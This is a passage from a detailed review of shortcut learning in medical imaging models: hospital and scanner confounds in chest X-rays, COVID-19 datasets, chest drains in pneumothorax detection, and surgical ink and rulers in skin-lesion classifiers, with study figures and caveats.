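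Zech and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no analysis plan before they began and that the hospitals used different labelling rules. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present if a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which was more liberal than the practice at the other two. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore come from labelling. The rest could reflect the patients, since most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were of inpatients. The data don't show how much each contributed, but a network that recognises the hospital can exploit either one.

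### What in the image reveals the hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. To find out which parts of the image it used, they divided 100 NIH images into a 7 × 7 grid. On average, 36 of the 49 regions were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. The corners and the metal markers for left and right were especially informative, but covering the markers would still leave many other clues.

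A network can even tell departments apart within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward scans and 32.8% of the emergency scans. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the image archive stored the emergency scans with inverted colours, so that air looked white. They only noticed this when they inspected the images by hand. So training and using a model at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem.

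Later studies removed the more obvious clues and found that networks could still recognise the source. In 2025, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* used 100,000 X-rays from each of four public archives: the NIH's, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from Spain. The researchers gave all the files the same format, compression and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners with black patches. A network still identified the correct archive about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

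The same researchers then reduced each image to thin white outlines of organs and other structures, which removed brightness and texture, and accuracy was still about 89%. The remaining clues could be the patients' build or how they stood, which the paper considers, but they could also be patterns in how the program traced the outlines.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, cropped images from the same four archives to the central 8 × 8 pixels. A network identified the correct archive for 73% of these patches. They also examined networks trained only to detect disease. A simple classifier using the internal features of any such network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals that had supplied none of the network's training data. The same features gave only 70 to 80% accuracy on the disease. The networks' features therefore contain information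 about the hospital, although that alone doesn't prove that their diagnoses depend on it.

### Why training takes the easier feature

The fall in a model's loss measures how much it gains by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which for each patient is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that gave every patient the overall pneumonia rate in the NIH and Mount Sinai data, about 10%, would have an average loss of 0.33 (with natural logarithms). If it could also recognise the hospital and gave each patient that hospital's rate, its average loss would be 0.22, about a third lower, without it having learned anything about lungs.

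Networks tend to learn simple features first and then have less to gain from difficult ones, even though a model could in principle learn the hospital and the disease equally well and use both. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this tendency in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, using pictures made of two halves. The lower half showed a coat or a dress, and the network had to identify which. The upper half showed something irrelevant that always corresponded to the correct answer during training.

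The researchers trained one network on pictures whose upper half was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than the clothing. They trained another on pictures whose upper half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier. Both networks scored above 99% on new pictures of the kind they were trained on. When the researchers blanked out the upper half, the first network still scored 99% because it had learned the clothing, while the second dropped to 51%, about the same as guessing. Two further comparisons showed the same pattern, but it was less clear in one of them, where a network with an easy shortcut still averaged 69%, with large differences between runs.

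Murali and colleagues measured an image's difficulty by its "prediction depth". At each successive layer of a network, they found the training images that the network represented most similarly to that image and took the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the number of layers after which this label no longer changes, so harder images have a greater depth. Difficulty also depends on the network, so a shortcut that one design learns easily may be useless to another.

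They then built a pneumonia dataset with 90% of its pneumonia images from CheXpert and 90% of its healthy images from MIMIC-CXR. Most predictions settled within the network's first four layers, and this was visible after the second pass through the training data. Pneumonia is difficult even for radiologists, so such early decisions are suspicious. Heatmaps of the fourth layer showed that the network relied on regions outside the lungs. The ordinary accuracy curves showed none of this. Early settling is only a warning sign, though, since some images of a disease may be easy to classify.

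If difficulty matters, shortcuts should do more damage for diseases that are hard to see. Compton and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models on data from two hospitals instead of one. The prevalence of both pneumonia and an enlarged heart varies a lot between hospitals, but adding a hospital usually improved detection of an enlarged heart, which is easier to see, and often worsened detection of pneumonia. They point out that differences in labelling could also explain this. Shrinking the images probably also favours the shortcut, since a network can recognise the hospital without the lost detail.

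### COVID-19: one source for the sick, another for the healthy

In Zech and colleagues' data, pneumonia was about thirty times as common at one hospital as at the other. The gap was even larger in datasets built early in the COVID-19 pandemic. X-rays of the new disease were scarce, so many teams took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. On such a dataset, a model that recognises the collection has a perfect AUC even if it uses no signs of COVID-19.

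DeGrave, Janizek and Lee assembled a dataset in the same way to see what models would learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, preprint 2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2021). The 408 positive X-rays came from an online repository that gathers images from scientific publications and other websites, and the negatives came from the NIH's archive of 112,120 X-rays. A model trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

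DeGrave and colleagues considered several other explanations. Simpler models, which some researchers expect to be less prone to confounding, had the same gap. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) suggests that adjusting every layer of a pretrained network for longer may teach it more shortcuts, but one of the simpler models kept the pretrained layers fixed and did no better. The labels were another possible cause. Images in publications probably show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Shortcuts are therefore the most likely explanation, although the published cases could still have been more severe.

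Heatmaps showed that the model sometimes used the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the published images, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. To check that the markers affected the prediction, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The marker from the positive image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85). The opposite swap divided the odds in the positive image by almost 300 (a log-odds decrease of 5.63). Swapping random patches of the same size generally had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These figures are for individual images, so they show how strongly such features can affect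 a prediction, not their average effect.

The researchers also trained a pair of networks to redraw negative images to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as they should if the networks had learned signs of the disease, but they also had different markers and borders. The classifier reliably changed its answer for the redrawn images, so the redrawing had changed most of the features it relied on.

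A second dataset took its 96,270 negatives from PadChest, which covers one hospital in Valencia, and its 1,596 positives from BIMCV-COVID-19+, which covers several hospitals in the same region. The same research team had also published both collections, so confounding seemed less likely than in the first dataset. But a model trained on these images also did well on held-out images from its own sources and poorly on the other dataset. The two collections differed in their hospitals and dates, and equipment or procedures may have changed in between.

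The remaining half of the performance may not come from the lungs either. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both datasets, and the difference in how patients were positioned also appeared in both. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that detects sex will do better than chance in both. DeGrave and colleagues infer that signs of disease account for only a minority of the performance, because half of it was lost and some of the rest is probably also due to shortcuts. They did not measure the share directly.

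These models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, because hospitals usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. There was evidence that several hospitals had installed one such model, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

Murali and colleagues later used the same combination of NIH negatives and online positives. As with their pneumonia dataset, most predictions settled in the first few layers, and heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs.

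### Contrast and sharpness

Markers and arrows are easy to crop or cover, but an acquisition signature that affects the whole image, such as its contrast or sharpness, is harder to remove. Contrast and sharpness depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. They also make disease visible, so adjusting them may alter the signs that a model is meant to detect.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built networks that detect only differences in contrast or sharpness. They took 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, split them at random into two groups and changed the contrast or sharpness of one group. Since nobody in either group was ill, a network could only tell the groups apart by the change. They then tested the detectors on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health, a hospital system in Michigan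 whose positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same period. The detectors could barely separate the positive patients from the negative ones, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56, but they did so perfectly after the researchers added an artificial difference in contrast or sharpness.

The sharpness detector separated COVID-19-positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 on COVIDx, a public dataset from the initiative behind COVID-Net. The contrast detector's AUC was 0.81. Neither detector was trained on COVID-19 labels. On three other datasets, from Wisconsin, Spain and a group of institutions, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

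Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers. The one trained on COVIDx had an internal AUC of 1.00 but scored only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other datasets. The one trained on Henry Ford's images had an internal AUC of 0.78 and scored 0.75 to 0.79 on the other datasets. Judged by internal AUC alone, the COVIDx model would have looked much better, although it performed worse on outside data.

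The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss was due to contrast and sharpness, because COVIDx may contain other shortcuts. The researchers also resized the COVIDx images directly but converted the others from the hospitals' original files, which could have lowered COVIDx's external scores. Still, the Henry Ford result suggests that collecting sick and healthy patients in the same place at the same time helps. The Spanish data also support this. DeGrave and colleagues had combined positives from the Valencia region with negatives from an older archive, and their model failed elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues used positives and negatives from the same regional project and found little trace of the contrast or sharpness cues.

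### Does data from more hospitals help?

Adding hospitals to the training data is often suggested as a way to help a model generalise. It exposes the model to more kinds of patients and machines, but if the hospitals have different rates of disease, it also creates an association between hospital and disease that no single hospital's data contains. In the data that Compton and colleagues used, for example, 9.25% of CheXpert X-rays had a pneumothorax label, compared with 0.31% of those from PadChest.

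The researchers made 108 comparisons between models trained on one archive and models trained on two, covering nine labels and every ordered pair of the four archives. In each comparison, they tested both models on the same patients, drawn from both hospitals. They divided these patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and reported accuracy in the group with the worst result rather than the average. Adding the second archive lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from the hospital that supplied it.

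Shortcuts are a plausible cause. A model that relies on the hospital should do better on sick patients from hospitals where the disease is common and healthy patients from hospitals where it is rare, and worse on the other two groups. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 comparisons. For most diseases, the losses were larger when the disease was rarer in the second archive. But worst-group accuracy, unlike the AUC, depends on the threshold for calling a patient sick, so a shift in the threshold may explain some of the losses.

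Pooling helped partly because it provided more images. With the training set size held constant, adding the second archive lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons.

They also tried discarding images, mostly healthy ones, until both hospitals had the same rate of disease. This balancing improved the pooled model in 45 of the 47 comparisons where pooling had hurt, but only 33 of those 45 models beat the model trained on one hospital. It made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where pooling had helped, probably because it threw away useful data.

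These findings are compatible with those of Zech and colleagues, who pooled data from two hospitals to detect one disease and got the highest AUC at a third hospital, in Indiana. Compton and colleagues instead looked for the worst-served group at the hospitals in the training set. Pooling can improve average performance and still harm a group for whom the hospital is misleading. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes the same trade-off for healthcare data more generally. More data tends to improve a model, but data from a dissimilar source can lower its accuracy overall or for the worst-served subgroup.

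Another approach is to pool images from several hospitals without their labels. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained a network on unlabelled X-rays from several sites, then fixed its features and trained a simple pneumonia classifier on labelled images from only one site. Using several sites in the first stage raised the AUC at other sites by about 0.095, possibly because the network could learn how images vary between hospitals without seeing which hospital had more pneumonia. Training the network to make the hospital harder to recognise reduced the information about the hospital in its features, but only sometimes raised the AUC.

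In more recent comparisons, models still perform worse outside the archive they were trained on. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of the four archives and tested them on all four. They used only X-rays taken with the beam passing from back to front, so that a difference in view could not explain the results. Performance fell substantially outside the training archive, and a separate network could identify almost perfectly which archive an X-ray came from. The drop was largest in measures such as the F1 score, which combines the share of sick patients a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. These measures also change with the prevalence of the disease, so part of the drop may come from differences in prevalence between archives rather than from the models.

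Differences in prevalence can also make an external test look easy. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray models, every entry in one task scored higher on external images from the NIH than on internal images from a PadChest collection. The internal test set had only 305 images, 80% of which showed scoliosis, a curved spine. The organisers warn that their measure, average precision, is sensitive to the mix of cases, and that the result doesn't mean models now generalise across hospitals.

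A hospital can also retrain a model on some of its own data before using it. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study across several Thai hospitals, cites earlier work by the same team in which models did worse on Thai patients and adapting them to local data closed much of the gap. Local data can contain shortcuts too, as it did in the two departments at Mount Sinai.

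## Which traces of care do models read in radiographs?

A model can pick up traces of how staff cared for each patient, such as the urgency of the order, the choice of machine, the patient's position or a treatment that has already begun. This can happen even when the model is trained and used at only one hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help it.

### Hip fractures at Mount Sinai

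Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured how much of this a network can pick up. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients, taken at Mount Sinai on 12 machines between 2008 and 2016. Of these images, 779 (3%) had a fracture label. For each image they also had five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, and whether the request mentioned pain or a recent fall) and 14 care-process variables. These are recorded facts about how care was delivered, such as the department, the scanner, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

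They ran each image through a network already trained on everyday photographs and compressed its 2,048 output values into ten numbers. They then fitted a separate simple model to predict each of the 20 targets (fracture and the 19 other variables) from those ten numbers. All 20 models beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for telling the two most common scanner models apart and 0.98 for identifying the manufacturer. It was about the same for the priority of the order (0.79) as for fracture (0.78).

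Most of these variables also predict fracture. A model given only the care-process variables had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model, and adding the image did not improve it. This would be expected if the image model had inferred the same variables imprecisely from the radiograph and learned little else.

To check whether a model relied on certain variables, Badgeley and colleagues built matched test sets. For each of the 207 fractures in the test data, they picked an X-ray without a fracture from a patient who was as similar as possible on those variables. Matching removes the advantage a model gets from the variables but should leave any advantage it gets from detecting the fracture itself.

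| Variables matched between fractures and controls | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| None (random controls) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and care-process variables | 0.52 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone made almost no difference, so a study balanced only for demographics would have missed the problem. The drop to 0.67 is harder to interpret. Matching on pain and falls also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two busiest scanners, presumably because staff send patients with different complaints to different machines. Equalising those odds may therefore account for some of the drop.

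The method made shortcuts more likely. It represented each image with ten numbers, which together captured only 68% of the variation between images, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. The researchers also shrank the X-rays to 299 × 299 pixels, which could have erased thin fracture lines. Only 572 training images had a fracture label. Software took the labels from radiologists' reports, and a report may describe a fracture visible only on another image from the same examination. Badgeley and colleagues acknowledge all this. They wanted to train and compare many models quickly, not to build the best one.

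### A model that passed the same test

They then repeated the matching test on a hip-fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had developed at the University of Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls, so a network can evidently learn to detect hip fractures without relying on the matched variables.

It is less clear why this model succeeded. Gale's team had about twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed a fracture. People had checked some of the labels by hand. All the patients came from an emergency department, while Mount Sinai's also included inpatients and outpatients. The care-process variables were more weakly associated with fracture in Adelaide, so they would have improved the predictions of a network trained there less.

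The Adelaide system also processed images differently. One network located the hip joint and cropped the X-ray around it, and another examined the cropped region at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Cropping removes markers at the edges, and the higher resolution preserves fine lines in the bone. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that both helped, but nobody tested the differences one at a time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

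The test in Adelaide was also easier to pass because fewer variables were available for matching, so it could have missed an unrecorded shortcut. Still, care-process variables seem unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.99, since a model given them as direct inputs reached only 0.89 in New York.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor who uses such a model already knows many of the facts it infers from the image, and may count them twice. Suppose 3% of hip X-rays show a fracture, and a priority order, which the doctor's own suspicion prompted, multiplies the odds by four. A patient with a priority order then has an 11% chance of a fracture. If the model gives this patient a high score only because it detects traces of the priority order, a doctor who takes the score as new evidence about the bone may multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 33%.

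Badgeley and colleagues simulated this reader with naive Bayes, a formula that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. They compared it with a model trained jointly on the image and the other variables, which could learn how these overlap. With the patient variables, the simulated reader had an AUC of 0.84 and the joint model 0.86. Adding the care-process variables raised these to 0.90 and 0.91.

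These losses are small, and the simulated reader still did better than the same variables without the image model (0.79 and 0.87). But the AUC depends only on ranking, so it can fail to reflect most of the harm. If the estimated risk for every patient with a priority order rises from 11% to 33%, their ranking relative to each other stays the same, but the doctor overestimates the risk for all of them. The experiment had no human readers, and real doctors might give the model's score less weight than the formula does, or more.

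### Chest drains

A chest drain is plainly visible in a radiograph, unlike an order's priority, which leaves only indirect traces. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a public reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known model trained on the NIH archive. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain. The team then labelled which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

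The AUC for all cases together was 0.87, which does not reveal the problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where one label covers several distinct kinds of case and the average hides a failure on one of them. It can happen without a shortcut. When they divided the Adelaide hip fractures by type, they found that Gale's model had caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

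They report that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, which doesn't quite fit the other figures. If both groups were compared with the same images of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size, or about 0.91. An overall AUC of 0.87 implies that closer to 60% had drains. The gap in AUC between the two groups is large either way.

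Every patient with an undiagnosed pneumothorax is in the group without drains. Once a network has learned to recognise the tube, training does little to make it learn the faint edge of a collapsed lung, which even radiologists often miss in small cases. Its errors therefore fall mostly on patients without drains. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider patients with a drain to be at almost no risk from theirs.

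### Is it the drain, or are untreated cases harder to see?

A model may score lower on untreated cases because it relies on drains or because those cases are harder. Doctors may leave the smallest pneumothoraces untreated, and those would be difficult for any model to detect. Radiologists in Munich collected data that help separate the two explanations.

In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues tested CheXNet and another model on 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. They also recorded tubes in patients without a pneumothorax. When they compared patients who had an untreated pneumothorax with patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax, the models could no longer tell the two groups apart. When they compared patients who had a large pneumothorax and a tube with patients who had neither, CheXNet's AUC rose to 0.875.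 This suggests that the models relied partly on the tubes, because tubes in patients without a pneumothorax should not matter so much if untreated cases were merely harder to see.

In a follow-up, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm in 40% of one-sided pneumothorax cases with a tube and 41% of those without, so size is unlikely to explain the difference there. Tubes were present in 74.9% of the one-sided cases and 12.7% of patients without a pneumothorax. These shares imply that a program that only looked for a tube would have an AUC of 0.81. The established models, trained on public data, reached at most 0.778.

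The same study compared two prototype algorithms from Siemens Healthineers. People had outlined the detached edge of the lung in 47% of the pneumothorax images used to train Algorithm 1 and in all of those used to train Algorithm 2.

| | All one-sided cases | With tube | Without tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 |

Algorithm 2 depended less on tubes, and for gaps wider than 1 cm the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. The outlines probably helped, but Algorithm 2 had also trained on images from more hospitals, including a few from the Munich hospital that supplied the test images.

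Some of the apparent false alarms throughout the Munich results may have been correct, because some patients with a tube and no pneumothorax visible on the X-ray may still have had a little trapped air.

### A commercial detector without the gap

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial product, Annalise CXR, on 2,557 chest examinations. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the heart and nearby structures to the other side. When they excluded examinations that showed a drain, neither AUC fell by more than 0.05, the margin they had chosen as clinically important.

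Seah and colleagues think the training labels explain this. Annalise CXR was trained to detect 124 findings, including drains, so its training favoured distinguishing a drain from a pneumothorax. They also tested three other subgroups: patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. The drop was largest for patients who were not upright, and posture was the only one of the four characteristics missing from the 124 labels. They note that this evidence is circumstantial, because a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

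The result is encouraging but has limits. Most of the researchers worked for the company, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. Only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain. A margin of 0.05 is wide at this level of performance, since a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Because the researchers excluded images with drains from both the sick and the healthy groups, they did not compare untreated patients with healthy ones who had a drain, which is the test the Munich models failed.

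Other developers treat the tube as a separate finding. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes software meant to find cases that doctors have missed, with one part that detects pneumothorax and another that detects chest tubes.

### Drains in newer models

More recent tests cover vision-language models, which learn by matching images with text such as radiology reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them on the NIH test images without further training. They used a version of the area under the precision-recall curve in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on pneumothorax with drains than without. The exception, CXR-CLIP, is not evidence of robustness, because it could not detect pneumothorax on a different archive,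 where its AUC was 0.45 (0.5 is chance).

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They kept its image network fixed and trained small classifiers on the network's internal features. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among images with drains and 0.812 among those without, a much smaller gap than CheXNet's.

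MedCLIP could still rely heavily on drains and score about the same in both groups, because a drain can't help to rank images that all have one. Pedersen and colleagues also found that among patients without a pneumothorax, the classifiers were more confident in their predictions for those labeled as having a drain. They interpret this as a sign of shortcut learning, but the evidence is fairly indirect.

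### How reliable are the drain labels?

All these measurements depend on knowing which images contain a drain, and the large public archives mostly don't record this. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled CheXpert images until they had found 300 pneumothoraces with drains. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, 2023) describes a larger effort, NEATX, which added labels for chest drains and other tubes to images from the NIH and PadChest. Its NIH portion covers 3,709 images, all with a pneumothorax label.

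Researchers have used software to supply missing drain labels. Murali and colleagues searched the Boston archive's radiology reports for terms such as "pigtail catheters", trained a drain detector on the matching images and ran it on the NIH archive. With these labels, they closely reproduced the difference that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. The agreement is reassuring because the two teams obtained their labels in such different ways.

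The drain labels are more doubtful for patients without a pneumothorax. NEATX contains no such patients from the NIH, so a detector trained on it has to label a kind of image that was missing from its training data. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, 63% of the pneumothorax images in the NIH test set were labelled as having a drain, which is plausible, but so were 46% of the others. In Munich, where all the patients were lying down and many were critically ill, the share among images without a pneumothorax was 13%. The detector probably reports many drains that aren't there. It also misses some. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain".

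Two other studies use similar labels. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a coding agent designed a drain detector that found every drain in a held-out part of NEATX and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. The researchers then applied it to the whole NIH archive and several others without checking the results by hand. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a detector with an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images, and discarded images with uncertain predictions. Label errors mix the two groups, which usually makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

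### Printed markers and metal in limb X-rays

The left and right markers that influenced DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 model also appear on limb X-rays, along with labels that identify the technician. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports an experiment by Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his collaborators. They trained three networks to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, using 40,561 images of arms, wrists and hands from MURA, a public Stanford dataset. One network was trained on the original images, one on images with a black box over the markers, and one on only the markers.

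The network given only the markers had an AUC of 0.638, so the markers carry some information about whether the limb is abnormal. A radiologist also examined heatmaps for 500 test images. The network trained on the original images emphasised the markers in 89% of them. With the markers covered, the emphasis moved to bones and other anatomy in 91%.

The AUCs don't support the near-total dependence on the markers that these percentages suggest. The network's AUC was 0.844 with the original images and 0.857 with the markers covered. If most of its ability had come from the markers, covering them should have lowered its AUC on test images from the same source. The markers seem to have hindered the network more than they helped it, and the heatmaps overstated their importance to the predictions.

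MURA also contains a much more conspicuous trace of care, metal that surgeons have implanted. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the dataset and measured an AUC of 0.98 for images with metalwork, compared with 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Detecting the metal isn't a shortcut here, because MURA's "abnormal" label includes it. But including these already treated cases raises the overall AUC, just as including patients with drains does.

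### Scanner and position

A marker can also reveal the scanner. Pedersen and colleagues used images from PadChest, a dataset from a single Spanish hospital. Nearly all the images came from two manufacturers' machines, in almost equal numbers. Those from one manufacturer, Imaging Dynamics, carry an "R" in the corner. A network could therefore recognise the manufacturer from the letter or from subtler differences in the image, and Pedersen and colleagues could not tell which.

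The counts suggest that the scanner's manufacturer helps the model identify pneumothorax. In the training data, the condition was almost eight times as common on Philips images as on Imaging Dynamics images. The AUC on the full test set was 0.875, higher than on the Philips images alone (0.801) or the Imaging Dynamics images alone (0.852). To reach 0.875 overall, the model must have correctly ranked at least 94% of the pairs in which the patient with pneumothorax was imaged on a Philips machine and the patient without it on an Imaging Dynamics machine. An enlarged heart was about equally common on both manufacturers' images, and its overall AUC of 0.905 lay between the AUCs for the two manufacturers, as it should if the scanner gives no help.

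Zech and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled data from two hospitals, but here it appears within a single hospital. The evidence is thin because the test set had only 82 images with pneumothorax, four of them from Imaging Dynamics machines. The hospital may also have used the Philips machines for sicker patients, whose X-rays would look different on any scanner.

A patient's position can also act as a shortcut, because injured and very ill patients often have their X-rays taken lying down. Position also changes where trapped air collects and how well it shows. When a model does worse on patients who are lying down, as Annalise CXR did, the cause may be a lost shortcut or a fainter sign of disease. The Munich studies avoided part of this problem by including only patients on their backs. Position therefore could not distinguish the sick from the healthy, and the tubes still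 had an effect.

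## Which shortcuts appear in skin photographs and tissue slides?

Skin photographs, like radiographs, show traces of medical care. Dermatologists often photograph a mole through a dermoscope, a lit magnifier held against the skin, sometimes over a layer of gel. Besides the mole, the image may show hair, gel bubbles, a ruler, a plaster, purple ink or dark corners where the round lens doesn't fill the square frame.

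Surgical ink and rulers are more common in photographs of cancers. Surgeons draw on the skin to mark what they intend to cut out, and they mostly cut out lesions that look dangerous. *CAMEO* (2026) points out that clinicians also measure the lesions that worry them. In both cases the path is lesion → clinician's suspicion → ink or ruler → image. The ink is real evidence of melanoma, but it adds nothing to what the clinician who drew it already knew.

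The camera used for a skin photograph can predict the diagnosis, just as the hospital did for chest X-rays. Much of the research uses the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, which combines images taken with different devices at several clinical centres. If one centre contributes mostly melanomas and its dermoscope produces images with dark corners, the corners will predict melanoma.

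### The same moles with and without ink

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether surgical ink on the skin can change a network's diagnosis. They photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without gentian violet ink, and cropped the marked images to remove the ink. A network trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe then scored all three sets. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

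| Images | Melanomas caught (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 moles) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Because the lesions were the same each time, differences between patients can't explain the 41 extra false alarms. The AUC fell much less than the specificity because ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike. Most melanomas still ranked above most moles, but many more moles crossed the threshold. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma, and the AUC might fall further.

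Cropped images gave better results than images that never had ink, so removing the ink can't explain all of the improvement. Cropping also removes other surroundings and makes the lesion fill more of the frame.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common around melanomas in the training images. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, since any unfamiliar mark might also cause a network to make errors.

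The same doubt applies to their later study of rulers, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021). They digitally added the scale bars of six manufacturers to images of 130 lesions and ran the images through a commercial network, Moleanalyzer-pro. Specificity was 87.9% without a bar and between 0% and 43.9% with four of the six bars. At 0%, the network classified every harmless mole as a melanoma. Two of the bars also significantly reduced the AUC, one of them to 0.520, which is close to guessing. Sensitivity did not change significantly with any bar. The large differences between bars show that the network responds to something more specific than the presence of a ruler.

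Experiments that plant an artefact in the training data can establish what causes a shortcut. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes networks trained on ISIC images after researchers had inserted an artificial microscope or timestamp into some of the images from one diagnostic class. The networks came to rely on the artefact, and how heavily they relied on it depended on the share of that class's images that contained it. A correlation in the training images is therefore enough to create this kind of shortcut, but the commercial networks may have acquired theirs in another way.

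### Training on images without the lesion

If the surroundings of a lesion predict its diagnosis, a network should be able to learn from the surroundings alone. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) tested this with 2,594 ISIC images of melanomas, moles and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless growths). They made three altered versions of the dataset. They blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible in the first, covered the outline with a black box in the second, and enlarged the box to at least 250 × 250 pixels of a 299 × 299 image, or about 70% of it, in the third. They trained and tested a separate set of networks on each version.

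A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment with the background replaced by the average of all the training images, which is the same for every patient. These are the AUCs from both studies:

| What the network could see | Real background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
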